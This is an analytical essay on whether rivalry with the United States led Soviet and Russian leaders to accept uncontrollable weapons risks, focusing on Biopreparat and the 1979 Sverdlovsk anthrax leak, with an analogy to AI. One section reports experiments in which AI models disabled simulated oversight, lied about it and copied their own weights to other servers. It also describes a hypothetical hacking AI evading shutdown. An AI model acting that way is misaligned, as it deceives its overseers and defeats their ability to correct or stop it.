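# Great-power rivalry and autocratic caution about uncontrollable technology

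## What does it mean for rivalry to override an autocrat's caution?

An autocracy is a state whose leaders face no free elections and no independent courts or press. Such leaders hold on to power largely by controlling armed force and information, so they have an unusually strong reason to avoid any technology they might not be able to control. Yet the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then built a vast secret industry to make them, much of it under an agency called Biopreparat. It also built Perimeter, a system designed to allow nuclear retaliation even if the leadership in Moscow was dead. Russia has since pursued Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. All of these programmes belong to a long competition with the United States, and the obvious explanation is that Soviet and Russian leaders feared falling behind more than they feared losing control.

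If that reading is right, it bears on how China's leaders might behave as they compete with the United States over artificial intelligence. In 2017, China's State Council announced a plan to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. The journalist Craig Addison then argued in the South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* that Beijing had to compete for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) even at the risk of releasing a power it could not control. As evidence of the Communist Party's caution, he cited its censors, who he wrote routinely banned supernatural stories from film and television because such stories suggest powerful forces beyond the party's control. He also argued that a government afraid of its own system would keep it locked up, which would limit what the system could do, and the runner-up would in effect win the race.

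Addison's column is an early and clear statement of the problem, but it is weak evidence of how Beijing thinks because he quoted no Chinese official. At the time, he could still report that most experts thought superintelligence was decades away, if it came at all. Chinese leaders have since made public statements about AI escaping control. In *Can China really lead the world in artificial intelligence*, a column in the same newspaper from about the same time, Robert Delaney instead suggested that the pursuit of ideological conformity might undermine China's ambitions in high technology.

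### Three ways to lose control

People use the phrase "losing control" for at least three different events, and an argument that slides from one to another proves nothing.

A containment failure happens when a dangerous material or device escapes the people handling it, as in a leak or an explosion. In 1979, for example, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed people living downwind. Such a leak harms people nearby but does not by itself weaken the ruler's control of the state.

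Command control is a leader's ability to make sure that a weapon always fires on the leader's order and never otherwise. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) describes the conflict between these two aims in nuclear planning as the always/never dilemma. Giving local commanders the ability to launch in advance allows a quicker response but increases the risk of a launch that nobody in the capital wanted. Adding locks and authorisations reduces the risk from a rogue officer but makes an enemy's first strike more dangerous.

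Nuclear command and control failed during the attempted coup of August 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, was on holiday in Crimea with the officers who looked after his "nuclear briefcase", the portable terminal through which he could authorise a strike. At 16:32 on 18 August the officers' communications went dead because the KGB, the Soviet security service, had cut the lines. According to testimony translated in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin 2004), a general taking part in the coup told the duty officer that this was how things should be. By the following evening the officers were on a plane to Moscow with the terminal, its memory wiped.

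Gorbachev could no longer have ordered a launch, but the barriers against a launch by someone else seem to have held. Operators in Moscow deactivated the nuclear briefcases of the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, both of whom backed the coup, and the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to block any order from the plotters. Accounts differ on whether any ability to launch remained. The colonel in charge of the president's nuclear link testified that without the president's terminal the whole command system was disabled. The head of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission held that the General Staff could still have retaliated without presidential authorisation, and Tsypkin sides with him. Two weeks later, Gorbachev told the US senator Sam Nunn that the weapons could not have been out of central control, though he had good reason to say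 so because he needed US support. The National Security Archive (2021), a Washington research group that published the record of the talk in English, notes that Nunn was not reassured.

Tsypkin attributes the weakness to politics rather than engineering. For an autocrat, part of the danger of a powerful weapon comes from colleagues. The General Staff officers let the KGB break the chain of command because they had feared it for decades. Vladimir Putin, a KGB veteran, apparently learned from this. As of 2004, his bodyguards, communications and bunkers were outside the main security service and under his own control.

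Loss of control of AI means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer correct or stop them. Published definitions vary in strictness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert assessment, uses the term only for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, covers people losing the ability to "reliably" direct, modify or shut down a model, so a system that only sometimes resisted shutdown could qualify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes passive cases, in which people cede control without any system working to take it.

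In one example, still hypothetical, a ministry orders its hacking system to stop, but the system has already copied itself to servers abroad and nobody can find all the copies. Researchers have produced parts of this behavior in laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In another experiment, a model copied code and parameters, which the researchers had presented as its own, to new servers. In February 2026 the report concluded that current systems lacked the full combination of abilities. The Singapore Consensus, published that August, described AI systems using limited abilities of this kind in certain scenarios, but treated the findings as evidence about component capabilities rather than proof that current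 systems could cause a full loss of control. Experts disagree widely about the larger danger. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

A chatbot that embarrasses censors does not count as uncontrollable if someone can still switch it off. Addison mentions one that a Chinese web platform took down after it answered a question about the "Chinese dream" with "To live in America".

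Soviet and Russian history includes containment failures and at least one serious failure of command control, but no case of AI systems escaping their operators. It is therefore relevant to AI only by analogy, as evidence of how rulers weigh a technical danger against a foreign rival.

### What a rival adds to the choice

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain from the attack. Winnefeld (2019) writes in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* that deterrence between nuclear powers is stable only if neither side can carry out a successful first strike.

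A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill a country's leaders, or cut their communications, before they can order retaliation. It threatens deterrence because even a large, intact arsenal won't deter an attack if nobody will be left to launch it.

A ruler who fears a coup wants as few people as possible to be able to launch nuclear weapons, but one who fears decapitation wants the ability to launch to survive his own death, which means trusting officers, or a machine, with more than he would like. Arceneaux observes that the tightest arrangements, which he calls assertive control, typically result from political distrust of the military and leave states more vulnerable to a first strike. This partly supports the idea that distrustful regimes put control first, though his claim is about nuclear states in general, not autocracies in particular. He classes China as assertive, but Russia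 and North Korea as conditional, meaning that their leaders hold control centrally in peacetime and hand launch ability down early in a crisis. All three plan against the United States, so having that rival does not lead every autocracy to the same arrangement.

Rulers can also be prone to threat inflation, which means rating a rival's capability or hostility higher than the available evidence supports. If a regime takes a risk out of this exaggerated fear, the case can still count as rivalry overriding caution. But the lesson is different, because better information might have led to a different decision.

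### Four tests

Override means that a regime knows of a control risk and accepts it because it fears falling behind a rival. That is a strong claim about what leaders knew and wanted, and a case should meet four tests before it counts:

1. The leaders knew of the risk.
2. Fear of a rival drove the decision.
3. A safer option existed.
4. The programme went on after a warning.

Rivalry can override an autocrat's caution only if the leadership knew about the hazard. Engineers may understand a hazard that the minister who signs the order does not, and bad news has fewer ways to reach leaders where no free press can report an accident. A laboratory memo is therefore weaker evidence of what leaders knew than the minutes of a leadership meeting.

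Motive is the hardest of the four to establish, because leaders can give security reasons for almost anything. In August 1945 Stalin reportedly told his bomb makers, "Provide the bomb—it will remove a great danger from us." The political scientist Scott Sagan, who quotes the request in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), says it looks like a textbook case of a state balancing against a rival, but its source is a Soviet publication from 1970. How a programme changes when the threat changes may be better evidence. According to the security explanation that Sagan sets out, South Africa built six atomic weapons as Cuban forces gathered in Angola, and destroyed them in 1991 after the danger of a Soviet-backed attack had gone. If a programme keeps growing after its rival has stood down, something other than security is probably driving it.

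Rivalry overrides caution only if leaders rejected an available safer option that would have weakened their competitive position. If they had no such option, their decision is weak evidence of how they weighed the danger of the technology against the danger from the rival. If a safer design would have countered the rival just as well, choosing the dangerous one counts against rivalry as the motive and raises the question of who stood to gain from it.

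If leaders continue a programme after a warning, such as an accident or a scientist's protest, that is good evidence that they were not simply ignorant of the danger. It is much weaker evidence against self-interest as the explanation, since the people who run a programme usually want it to continue whatever has happened.

### Explanations that compete with rivalry

Three other explanations could account for the same behaviour: prestige, the interests of the institutions that build the weapons, and ignorance of the hazard.

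Sagan supplies the theory behind prestige and institutional interests. He challenged the near-consensus "security model", in which states seek nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet in another way. He added a domestic politics model, in which weapons serve the parochial interests of politicians and bureaucracies, and a norms model, in which they symbolise a state's modernity and identity. He concluded that each model explains some past cases quite well and others quite poorly. In *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, Farago (2025) compares several national cases and argues that the security model still comes first, because security concerns themselves shape the political and normative pressures.

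Sagan and Farago disagree about why a state acquires nuclear weapons or gives them up, while override concerns the hazards a state accepts along the way, so their dispute weakens the idea of override less than it might seem to. A government can want a deterrent for sound security reasons and still end up with a reckless design because a design bureau needed the contract. There is plenty of evidence that Moscow feared Washington, but it does not settle why Moscow accepted a particular danger.

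Each explanation implies different evidence. A weapon built for prestige abroad has to be visible, so years of secrecy count against that explanation. If institutional interest drove a programme, it should outlast both the threat that justified it and the leaders who approved it. If leaders did not know that a project could escape their control, they had no caution to override, and the programme should change once they learn of the danger.

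### Why disasters alone would mislead

A list of accidents that each had a superpower contest behind them would not show that rivalry makes autocrats reckless, because autocrats who stayed cautious may have faced rivalry just as often. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) demonstrates this problem in research on development. Scholars had looked at five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), found that all of them repressed or co-opted organised labour, and inferred that repression helps growth. Geddes scored labour repression from 1 to 4 across a much wider set of developing countries and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Differences in repression were associated with 56 per cent of the variation in growth within East Asia, but only 7 per cent across the wider set, where more repressive countries grew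 slightly more slowly on average. Slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often as fast-growing ones.

The Soviet Union made its major weapons decisions after 1945, both cautious and reckless, during its rivalry with the United States. Finding rivalry behind the disasters therefore explains little until someone has checked the cases of restraint. Disasters are also a poor sample because accidents depend on luck as well as decisions, so the comparison should include an automatic launch system that never misfired as well as a laboratory that leaked. Studying Russia alone would not be enough either. Geddes's East Asian result came from choosing countries by region, and because growth there was unusually high, this biased the answer just as choosing the fastest-growing countries would have.

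Restraint is harder to find in the record. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control, while technologies that nobody built become obscure footnotes. He counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons ("death dust"). A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early attempt at an internet-like network.

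A cancelled project is not necessarily a sign of caution about control. Maas warns that motives are hard to recover, and that cost, redundancy or infighting within the state was sometimes the cause. Restraint needs testing just as override does. Leaders must have given up something they thought useful against a rival because they doubted they could control it. Collier and Mahoney's *Insights and Pitfalls*, a study of selection bias in qualitative research, adds that such debates stall when scholars disagree about which outcome they are explaining and which cases make a fair comparison. For override, the outcome is a decision to accept or refuse a known control risk, whether or not anything later went wrong. The fair comparison is with other autocracies that faced a serious rival and the same kind of choice.

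## How did the Soviet Union come to build biological weapons after signing the ban?

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. The US army destroyed its stockpile over the next three years, with reporters watching, and began converting its laboratories. Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal until 1971. According to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators then cut a ban on research and on-site inspections from the British draft. Both governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

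The Soviet leadership had decided to break the treaty before signing it. At the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg, the Central Committee of the Communist Party under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from 1928. When it ratified the treaty in 1975, the Soviet government claimed that it had no biological weapons to declare, according to slides on the programme's history from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland.

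### Who proposed the expansion, and who approved it

In the late 1960s the programme was close to failure. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports a claim by Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, that the military command considered closing it. Most senior officials in the Defence Ministry had come to think nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, and his opponents could not openly teach or practise genetics until 1964. Few Soviet microbiologists understood molecular biology when Western scientists began to cut and recombine DNA.

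Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good contacts in the West, saw how far behind his country was. He was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum arguing that applying the new biotechnology to weapons was vital to national defence and would need the kind of long commitment that had produced the Soviet atomic bomb. CISSM lists three other scientists who signed it. Zilinskas's account of its contents comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989. Pasechnik had never read it and knew of it only from friends at the Academy of Sciences. The evidence for Ovchinnikov's role is stronger than the evidence for the memorandum, because former weapons scientists interviewed for a 2012 history of the programme agreed almost unanimously that he did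 more than anyone else to win political support.

His ally in the army was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, the physician who ran the General Staff directorate responsible for germ weapons. Smirnov needed to answer colleagues who thought his directorate was achieving nothing, and genetic engineering let him do so.

Accounts differ on the date of the formal approval. Zilinskas describes a top-secret edict of 1971 that gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, followed in 1974 by an edict on biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* dates Brezhnev's secret decree to 1973. In a 2013 interview, Vadim Ivanov, then director of Ovchinnikov's old institute, also dated the first joint decree of party and government to 1973. The most likely explanation is that the leaders approved the expansion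 in 1971 and issued the detailed orders over the next two or three years.

Brezhnev's own role is less clear. He disliked military questions and left them to the Defence Ministry. Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff officer, recalled that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide on using nuclear weapons. Zilinskas concludes that officials did not question biotechnology once Brezhnev had made his support known, and that the General Staff decided how to use it militarily. This is a reconstruction, because the documents from the time are still classified and the officers who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

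### An arms industry under civilian cover

A new 15th Directorate of the General Staff, led by Smirnov, took charge of the expanded programme. The Defence Ministry kept its own microbiological institutes, the weapons stockpile and the main peacetime production plants. The Agriculture Ministry worked on crop and livestock diseases under the code name Ekology. The Health Ministry contributed research, some of it from its plague-control institutes. A new organisation, Biopreparat, presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but secretly reported to the 15th Directorate. The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet arms production, coordinated the work, and institutes of the Academy of Sciences supplied research.

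Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across the four main branches, plus a large open-air testing site on an island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a similar count of five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. NTI puts Biopreparat alone at about 38 facilities in 1990 and warns that some did no weapons work.

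The staff figures are rougher. NTI cites an estimate of about 65,000 people for the whole complex, with 30,000 to 40,000 in Biopreparat, of whom about 9,000 were key scientists and engineers. It gives approximately 15,000 for the Defence Ministry's institutes and 10,000 for agriculture. The three branches total 55,000 to 65,000, so the usual figure is the top of the range. NTI puts spending at 100 to 200 million roubles a year at the programme's height, which is only about 1,500 to 3,100 roubles per employee for wages, buildings and equipment. Either the budget figure omits a good deal or the headcount includes many people who did ordinary civilian work.

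At least seven or eight of the plants existed mainly to start production when a major war looked likely. Leitenberg says that together they could have made thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to. CISSM points out that such plants imply that the Soviet Union intended to use the weapons, and that after 1971 such use could hardly have been retaliation in kind, since the United States no longer had biological weapons.

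Despite this investment, the genetic work contributed little to the arsenal. The Defence Ministry was unenthusiastic about the new methods and partly kept to its old ones. According to CISSM, some engineered agents had been tested by 1990, but the stockpile still held only older, unmodified agents.

### What officials knew about the dangers

The programme had a fatal accident long before 1971. In 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of the army's biological institute outside Moscow, unknowingly caught plague during a vaccine experiment. He travelled into the capital to report on his progress and infected two other people. All three died, and only quick action by the city's health authorities stopped the disease from spreading further. Kremlin officials decided that the institute's work had endangered Moscow, and they dealt with the risk by ordering the institute to move to an island in a lake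 about 350 kilometres away. This is the best evidence that Soviet leaders understood the risk of a containment failure.

The lesson did not last, or did not extend to other cities. In 1949 scientists from the same military organisation began work at a new plant in a former infantry school in Sverdlovsk, a large industrial city in the Urals. The plant leaked anthrax thirty years later. Another military institute, for viruses, opened near Zagorsk, not far from Moscow, and one of Biopreparat's main institutes was in Leningrad. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the memoir of a former Biopreparat official, describes stockpiles of anthrax, plague and smallpox near Moscow and other Russian cities. Open-air trials, however, took place on the Aral Sea island, which Zilinskas notes was remote enough to make them comparatively safe and hard to spy on.

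Even there, the isolation failed at least once, when wind carried smallpox virus from a trial to a research ship. A scientist aboard was infected and took the disease home to the port of Aralsk, where several people died. Zilinskas's text dates the outbreak to 1972, but NTI and an earlier monograph he co-edited date it to 1971, the year the leadership approved the expansion. Soviet health authorities kept the outbreak secret, and nobody has shown that the Politburo knew of it before the decision.

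Officers also knew that germs make poor battlefield weapons. They act slowly, the wind can turn, and a contagious disease can spread back to the army that released it. Alibek and Handelman write that in the 1920s the programme's scientists fitted crop sprayers to low-flying aircraft and hoped the wind would not blow the wrong way. NTI describes later Soviet plans to use biological weapons 100 to 150 kilometres behind the enemy's front line, partly because planners feared infecting their own troops. Planners reserved the most contagious diseases for distant enemy populations. In a war with China, disease could have spread back to the Soviet Union, since no ocean separates the two countries, and Zilinskas reasons that planners would have had to avoid contagious agents there.

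Living organisms are also unpredictable before release. In *Book Review*, an assessment of the 2012 history, Carus (2014) notes that microbes often gain or lose traits unexpectedly, while a weapon designer needs predictability above all. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the Soviet programme never perfected delivery vehicles such as missile warheads, which suggests that leaders were undecided about how and when to use the weapons. They are unlikely to have thought the weapons would be easy to control.

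### Secrecy and the people who might have objected

The Soviet biological weapons programme was more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. Each Biopreparat institute told outsiders and junior staff that it did civilian work, and told staff with more access that it studied defence against germ attack. Only people with a special clearance were officially told that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, the programme's virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 staff had that clearance, according to CISSM. Many others must have guessed. Domaradskij said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand what the work was for.

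Biopreparat scientists later claimed nobody had told them about the treaty. The party newspaper *Pravda* reported that the treaty had taken effect but did not print the articles listing what it banned. Two KGB departments at every institute controlled its documents and communications. A scientist worried about safety or legality could not go to a newspaper, a court or an elected legislator, and risked punishment for telling a foreigner.

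Secrecy also kept other parts of the government from checking the military. In May 1990, after Pasechnik's defection, the United States and Britain formally accused Moscow of breaking the convention. The Military-Industrial Commission and Biopreparat drafted the reply, and Ken Alibek, then a colonel and Biopreparat's deputy director, took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov reportedly told him he knew that "none of what is written here is true", though the exact words are uncertain, because Alibek's memoir has Karpov calling the document a lie from beginning to end. But Central Committee papers show that Karpov's ministry had clashed with the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, that January and then backed down.

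Karpov's lack of power is more relevant to rulers' caution than his honesty, which retellings of the exchange often emphasise. He held high office and knew that the official account was false, yet his ministry had given way to the army. CISSM lists four people who, by 1990, "know everything": Yazov, the head of the KGB, the party secretary for the defence industry and Mikhail Gorbachev. The foreign minister was not among them. Leitenberg adds that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. The secrecy that hid the programme from foreigners also let its managers control what the leaders learned about it, including how safe it was.

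### How far to trust Alibek

Much of the popular picture of the programme comes from Alibek, who became first deputy chief of Biopreparat in 1988, defected to the United States in 1992 and published his memoir in 1999. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent about a decade on their 900-page history, published in 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they interviewed about a dozen of the programme's former scientists and consulted dozens of other sources. The two accounts agree on the broad outline, including the ministries involved and the false civilian front, and Alibek's figure of more than forty sites matches Leitenberg's count.

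The sources disagree most sharply about missiles. Alibek says that at a meeting at army headquarters in the winter of 1988 he learned of a decision to arm the SS-18, a giant intercontinental missile, with disease agents, and that he calculated how long the preparations would take. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that no such system was ever completed or tested. CISSM adds that the claim does not appear in Alibek's debriefings and that American intelligence does not believe the system existed. It also says that work on the idea had begun and stalled in the 1970s, although Alibek says that nobody had considered the missile for this purpose before. The dispute affects which countries the weapons could have threatened. Leitenberg argues that without a missile, the Soviet Union could not have reached the continental United States apart from Alaska, so its targets would have been in Europe or China.

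Other claims by Alibek have also been disputed. He thought a Soviet germ attack on the Germans started the 1942 outbreak of tularemia, a bacterial disease, among Soviet soldiers at Stalingrad. CISSM calls this allegation spurious. Experts consulted for *Science without conscience is the death of the soul*, a review in The New York Review of Books, found his figure for annual smallpox production improbably high.

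Alibek is a good witness on Biopreparat's institutes, cover identities and dealings with the ministries, which he ran himself. He is a weaker witness on deployment. By his own account, Biopreparat paid little attention to it, and he had never met officers from the unit responsible until that 1988 meeting. He has no first-hand knowledge of the 1971 decision because he joined Biopreparat only in the mid-1970s. He also wrote to persuade a public that he thought dangerously complacent.

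Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed mostly laboratory scientists and managers without access to high-level decisions, and they say they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to attack. Carus finds it hard to believe that such a large programme had only the two crude delivery systems that Leitenberg and Zilinskas could document. Their finding on the SS-18 is still the better supported, because the American intelligence view agrees with it, but it does not prove that the Soviet military had no other delivery systems.

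### Does the 1971 decision count as override?

To show that rivalry overrode caution, a case needs evidence that leaders knew of the danger, acted out of fear of a rival, had a safer option and went on after a warning. There is good evidence that the people who ran the Soviet programme knew of the danger, but little evidence that those who approved it did. Smirnov had overseen germ weapons since before the Second World War and must have known about accidents, and the Kremlin had moved an institute because of one. But there is no record of anyone telling Brezhnev in 1971 what a leak might do, and since he left military matters to his generals, he could easily have approved the plan without asking.

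Fear of the United States is a plausible motive. A secret decree of August 1967 reviewed the American chemical and biological programme and called for corresponding Soviet preparations, though it is known only from an archive index. The General Staff believed the overall balance of power favoured the Americans. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could warn that the Pentagon would exploit genetic engineering, and many Soviet officials suspected that Nixon's renunciation was a sham.

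Some evidence suggests other motives. Several of the scientists interviewed said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and used them to gain power and money for biology. He supposedly explained that the Central Committee would never pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal. CISSM suggests that some leaders may have seen the American withdrawal as a chance to gain an advantage. If so, rivalry would still have driven the decision, but more through hope of getting ahead than fear of falling behind. Too much of the record is missing to settle the motive.

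The Soviet Union had a safer option. The convention permitted research on vaccines and protection, in which Soviet scientists were strong, and the edict of 1974 showed that the state could pay for modern biology without building weapons. Doubters in the Defence Ministry argued that the nuclear arsenal already did the job, so by their reckoning giving up biological weapons would have weakened the military little. The best case for the weapons, as Zilinskas reconstructs it, is that epidemics might have crippled America's recovery after a nuclear war that left the Soviet Union worse off. But the weapons would have had to reach American cities, and if Leitenberg is right, they could not. A hidden arsenal also could not deter anyone. Because the weapons were a poor answer to the threat that was supposed to justify them, rivalry is a less convincing explanation of why Moscow wanted them, though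 a mistaken fear could still have driven the choice.

The evidence on how Soviet leaders responded to warnings is mixed. The programme continued after the smallpox deaths at Aralsk, but the people who could have stopped it may never have learned of the outbreak. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 is a better test, because foreign governments protested to Moscow about it and the leadership had to decide how to answer.

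## What did the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak change?

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, an army settlement in the south of Sverdlovsk, and drifted over homes and factories downwind. At least 66 people died in the next six weeks. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and stopped making anthrax at the site. Two years later it ordered the work to resume in Kazakhstan, and the weapons programme continued after the Soviet Union dissolved.

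The leak came from Compound 19, which the army ran for the Defence Ministry. It is easy to blame Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm, because the best-known account comes from Alibek, one of its officials. Alibek was working in Siberia at the time. He and Handelman write that he first heard of an accident that June, from a visiting colonel, and later pieced the story together from people who had been at the plant and officers who had directed the cleanup.

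When the army set up its Sverdlovsk laboratory in 1949, the site was well outside the city. Fifteen years later the city had grown around it, according to *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, a Scientific American article co-written by scientists who studied the victims' tissue. The Defence Ministry upgraded the plant anyway, so that it could make anthrax by the ton. The Kremlin had moved an institute out of Moscow in 1937, but the Sverdlovsk laboratory stayed where it was.

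### How the spores got out

The plant dried fermented anthrax and ground it into a powder fine enough to inhale. Filters on the exhaust pipes kept the dust inside. The most detailed accounts agree that the staff ran a dryer with a filter missing but disagree about how that happened.

In Alibek's version, a technician took out a clogged filter and left a note asking for a replacement. The shift supervisor, Lieutenant Colonel Nikolai Chernyshov, failed to copy the note into the logbook. The next shift's manager found nothing unusual in the logbook and started the machines, and several hours passed before a worker noticed that the filter was missing. Scientific American reports that the day crew removed two filters to check how well they were working. The day crew later claimed to have warned the operations centre not to use that dryer, but the night crew never got the message. With filters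 missing, another one clogged and burst, and the air pressure jumped. A worker noticed immediately, but the process took three hours to shut down.

In both versions, the machines could run without their filters, and the only safeguard was a message between shifts. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) cites local sources for a vaguer account, in which routine maintenance compromised the filters. The first émigré reports to reach the West described an explosion, but none of these later accounts mentions one.

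The Russian military has denied the leak. In a 1998 newspaper interview that Wampler and Blanton (2001) reproduce in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev said that the laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. He said he had compared three explanations by computer and that deliberate sabotage scored highest. He also claimed that nobody on the base, Compound 19, fell ill, but the Russian government's list of the dead includes five of its residents.

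### How investigators traced the cloud

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had long found the Soviet explanation plausible, and he told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. In 1992 and 1993 he led a team to the city to check. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports the results. The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the team had to rebuild the case list from other sources. They started with 68 names that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate families. They interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of them, inspected gravestones and read pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. After dropping three people whose tissue did not support the diagnosis and adding one unidentified man, they counted 66 deaths. They also found 11 survivors.

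The team then worked out where the patients had been in the daytime during the first week of April. They knew both home and workplace for 66 of the 77 patients. When they put workers at their workplaces and pensioners at home, 57 of the 66 were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Of the remaining six, three had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them into it.

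The leak can be dated to Monday 2 April from five male patients who lived and worked outside the affected area. They had attended reserve training at Compound 32, the army base next door, where classes began that morning. Records from the city's airport show that the wind blew along the line of the strip for most of that day, but came from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of reports during the rest of April. The first patients fell ill on 4 April.

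Livestock died along the same line. The team found reports of anthrax in six villages. In the furthest, Abramovo, 50 kilometres from the compound, seven sheep and a cow died or had to be slaughtered. Soviet doctors had said that the disease began in animals in late March and then spread to people through meat. The earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis came on 5 April, three days after the wind blew along that line. Other papers mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March, but the team found no diagnosis for it.

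Contaminated meat cannot explain this pattern, because its victims would have fallen ill according to where they bought and ate their food, not where they were on one windy Monday. The autopsies also pointed to inhaled spores, although Soviet doctors had classed 79 of their 96 cases as intestinal. Some victims fell ill up to six weeks after exposure, much later than doctors expected, but experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks. The team could not explain why no patient was under 24.

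Alibek dates the leak to Friday 30 March and suspects that the KGB altered the dates on the first medical reports. But the reservists weren't at the base until Monday 2 April, as one family's diary notes prove. They also went home every evening, so a release by a night crew after work that day fits poorly too. The accounts of the missing filter are probably wrong about the hour or the shift.

How much anthrax escaped is also in dispute. Meselson and colleagues based their estimate on a ceramics factory downwind, where about 2 per cent of one large workshop's staff caught the disease. Assuming that 8,000 inhaled spores would kill half of those exposed, and that people vary widely in susceptibility, they calculated that as few as nine spores each could have killed 2 per cent. Using a model of how the cloud spread, they then estimated a release of about four billion spores, or a few milligrams.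 Less favourable assumptions raised the estimate to nearly a gram. American military intelligence had estimated up to 10 kilograms. The difference mattered because a few milligrams could have come from vaccine research, which the treaty allowed, while kilograms suggested production. Accounts of an industrial drying line have since made the vaccine explanation hard to believe, even if the release was small.

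Sahl and colleagues later sequenced bacterial DNA from two victims, using tissue that local pathologists had saved, and found a natural strain with no sign of genetic engineering or added drug resistance. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, an earlier comparison of DNA markers, was consistent with reports that the strain came from a rodent in the city of Kirov. According to Alibek, a defective reactor at the army's Kirov plant leaked anthrax into the sewers in 1953, and disinfection never quite removed it. Three years later an army biologist caught a sewer rodent carrying a more virulent form, and his superiors ordered him to cultivate it. If he is right, the weapon that leaked at Sverdlovsk was itself developed from an earlier leak.

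### What the cover story cost

Officials told residents that meat sold on the black market had caused the deaths. According to Alibek, the authorities jailed several vendors to make this convincing, and KGB officers posing as doctors brought families falsified death certificates. In June 1980 the state news agency TASS announced that doctors had treated all the patients successfully. Chas (2022) notes that the Soviet health ministry added to the story in 1986, saying the outbreak came from a slaughterhouse that had turned infected cattle into bone meal.

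The army did not tell local doctors what they were treating, and the doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, nine days after the release. The case table that Meselson and colleagues published shows that at least 21 people had died by the end of that day. Antibiotics work well against inhaled anthrax before the bacteria release their toxins and poorly afterwards, so early warning mattered a great deal. Of the 66 people who died, at least 26 first felt ill on 12 April or later, so they carried the spores for ten days or more while preventive treatment might still have saved them.

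The false explanation probably also misdirected the help that did arrive. Medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households and disinfected their kitchens. Those measures made sense for contaminated meat but would have missed workmates who had breathed the same air. From mid-April, clinics vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible in the worst-hit district. They excluded anyone over 55, although pensioners had been among the first to die. Nobody knows how many lives an honest warning would have saved.

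Alibek also alleges that the local party chief's order to scrub trees and hose down roofs stirred up the spores and infected more people. Meselson and colleagues think few if any people inhaled spores this way, because settled spores do not easily become airborne again and because new cases fell steadily from week to week. Their evidence is stronger on this point.

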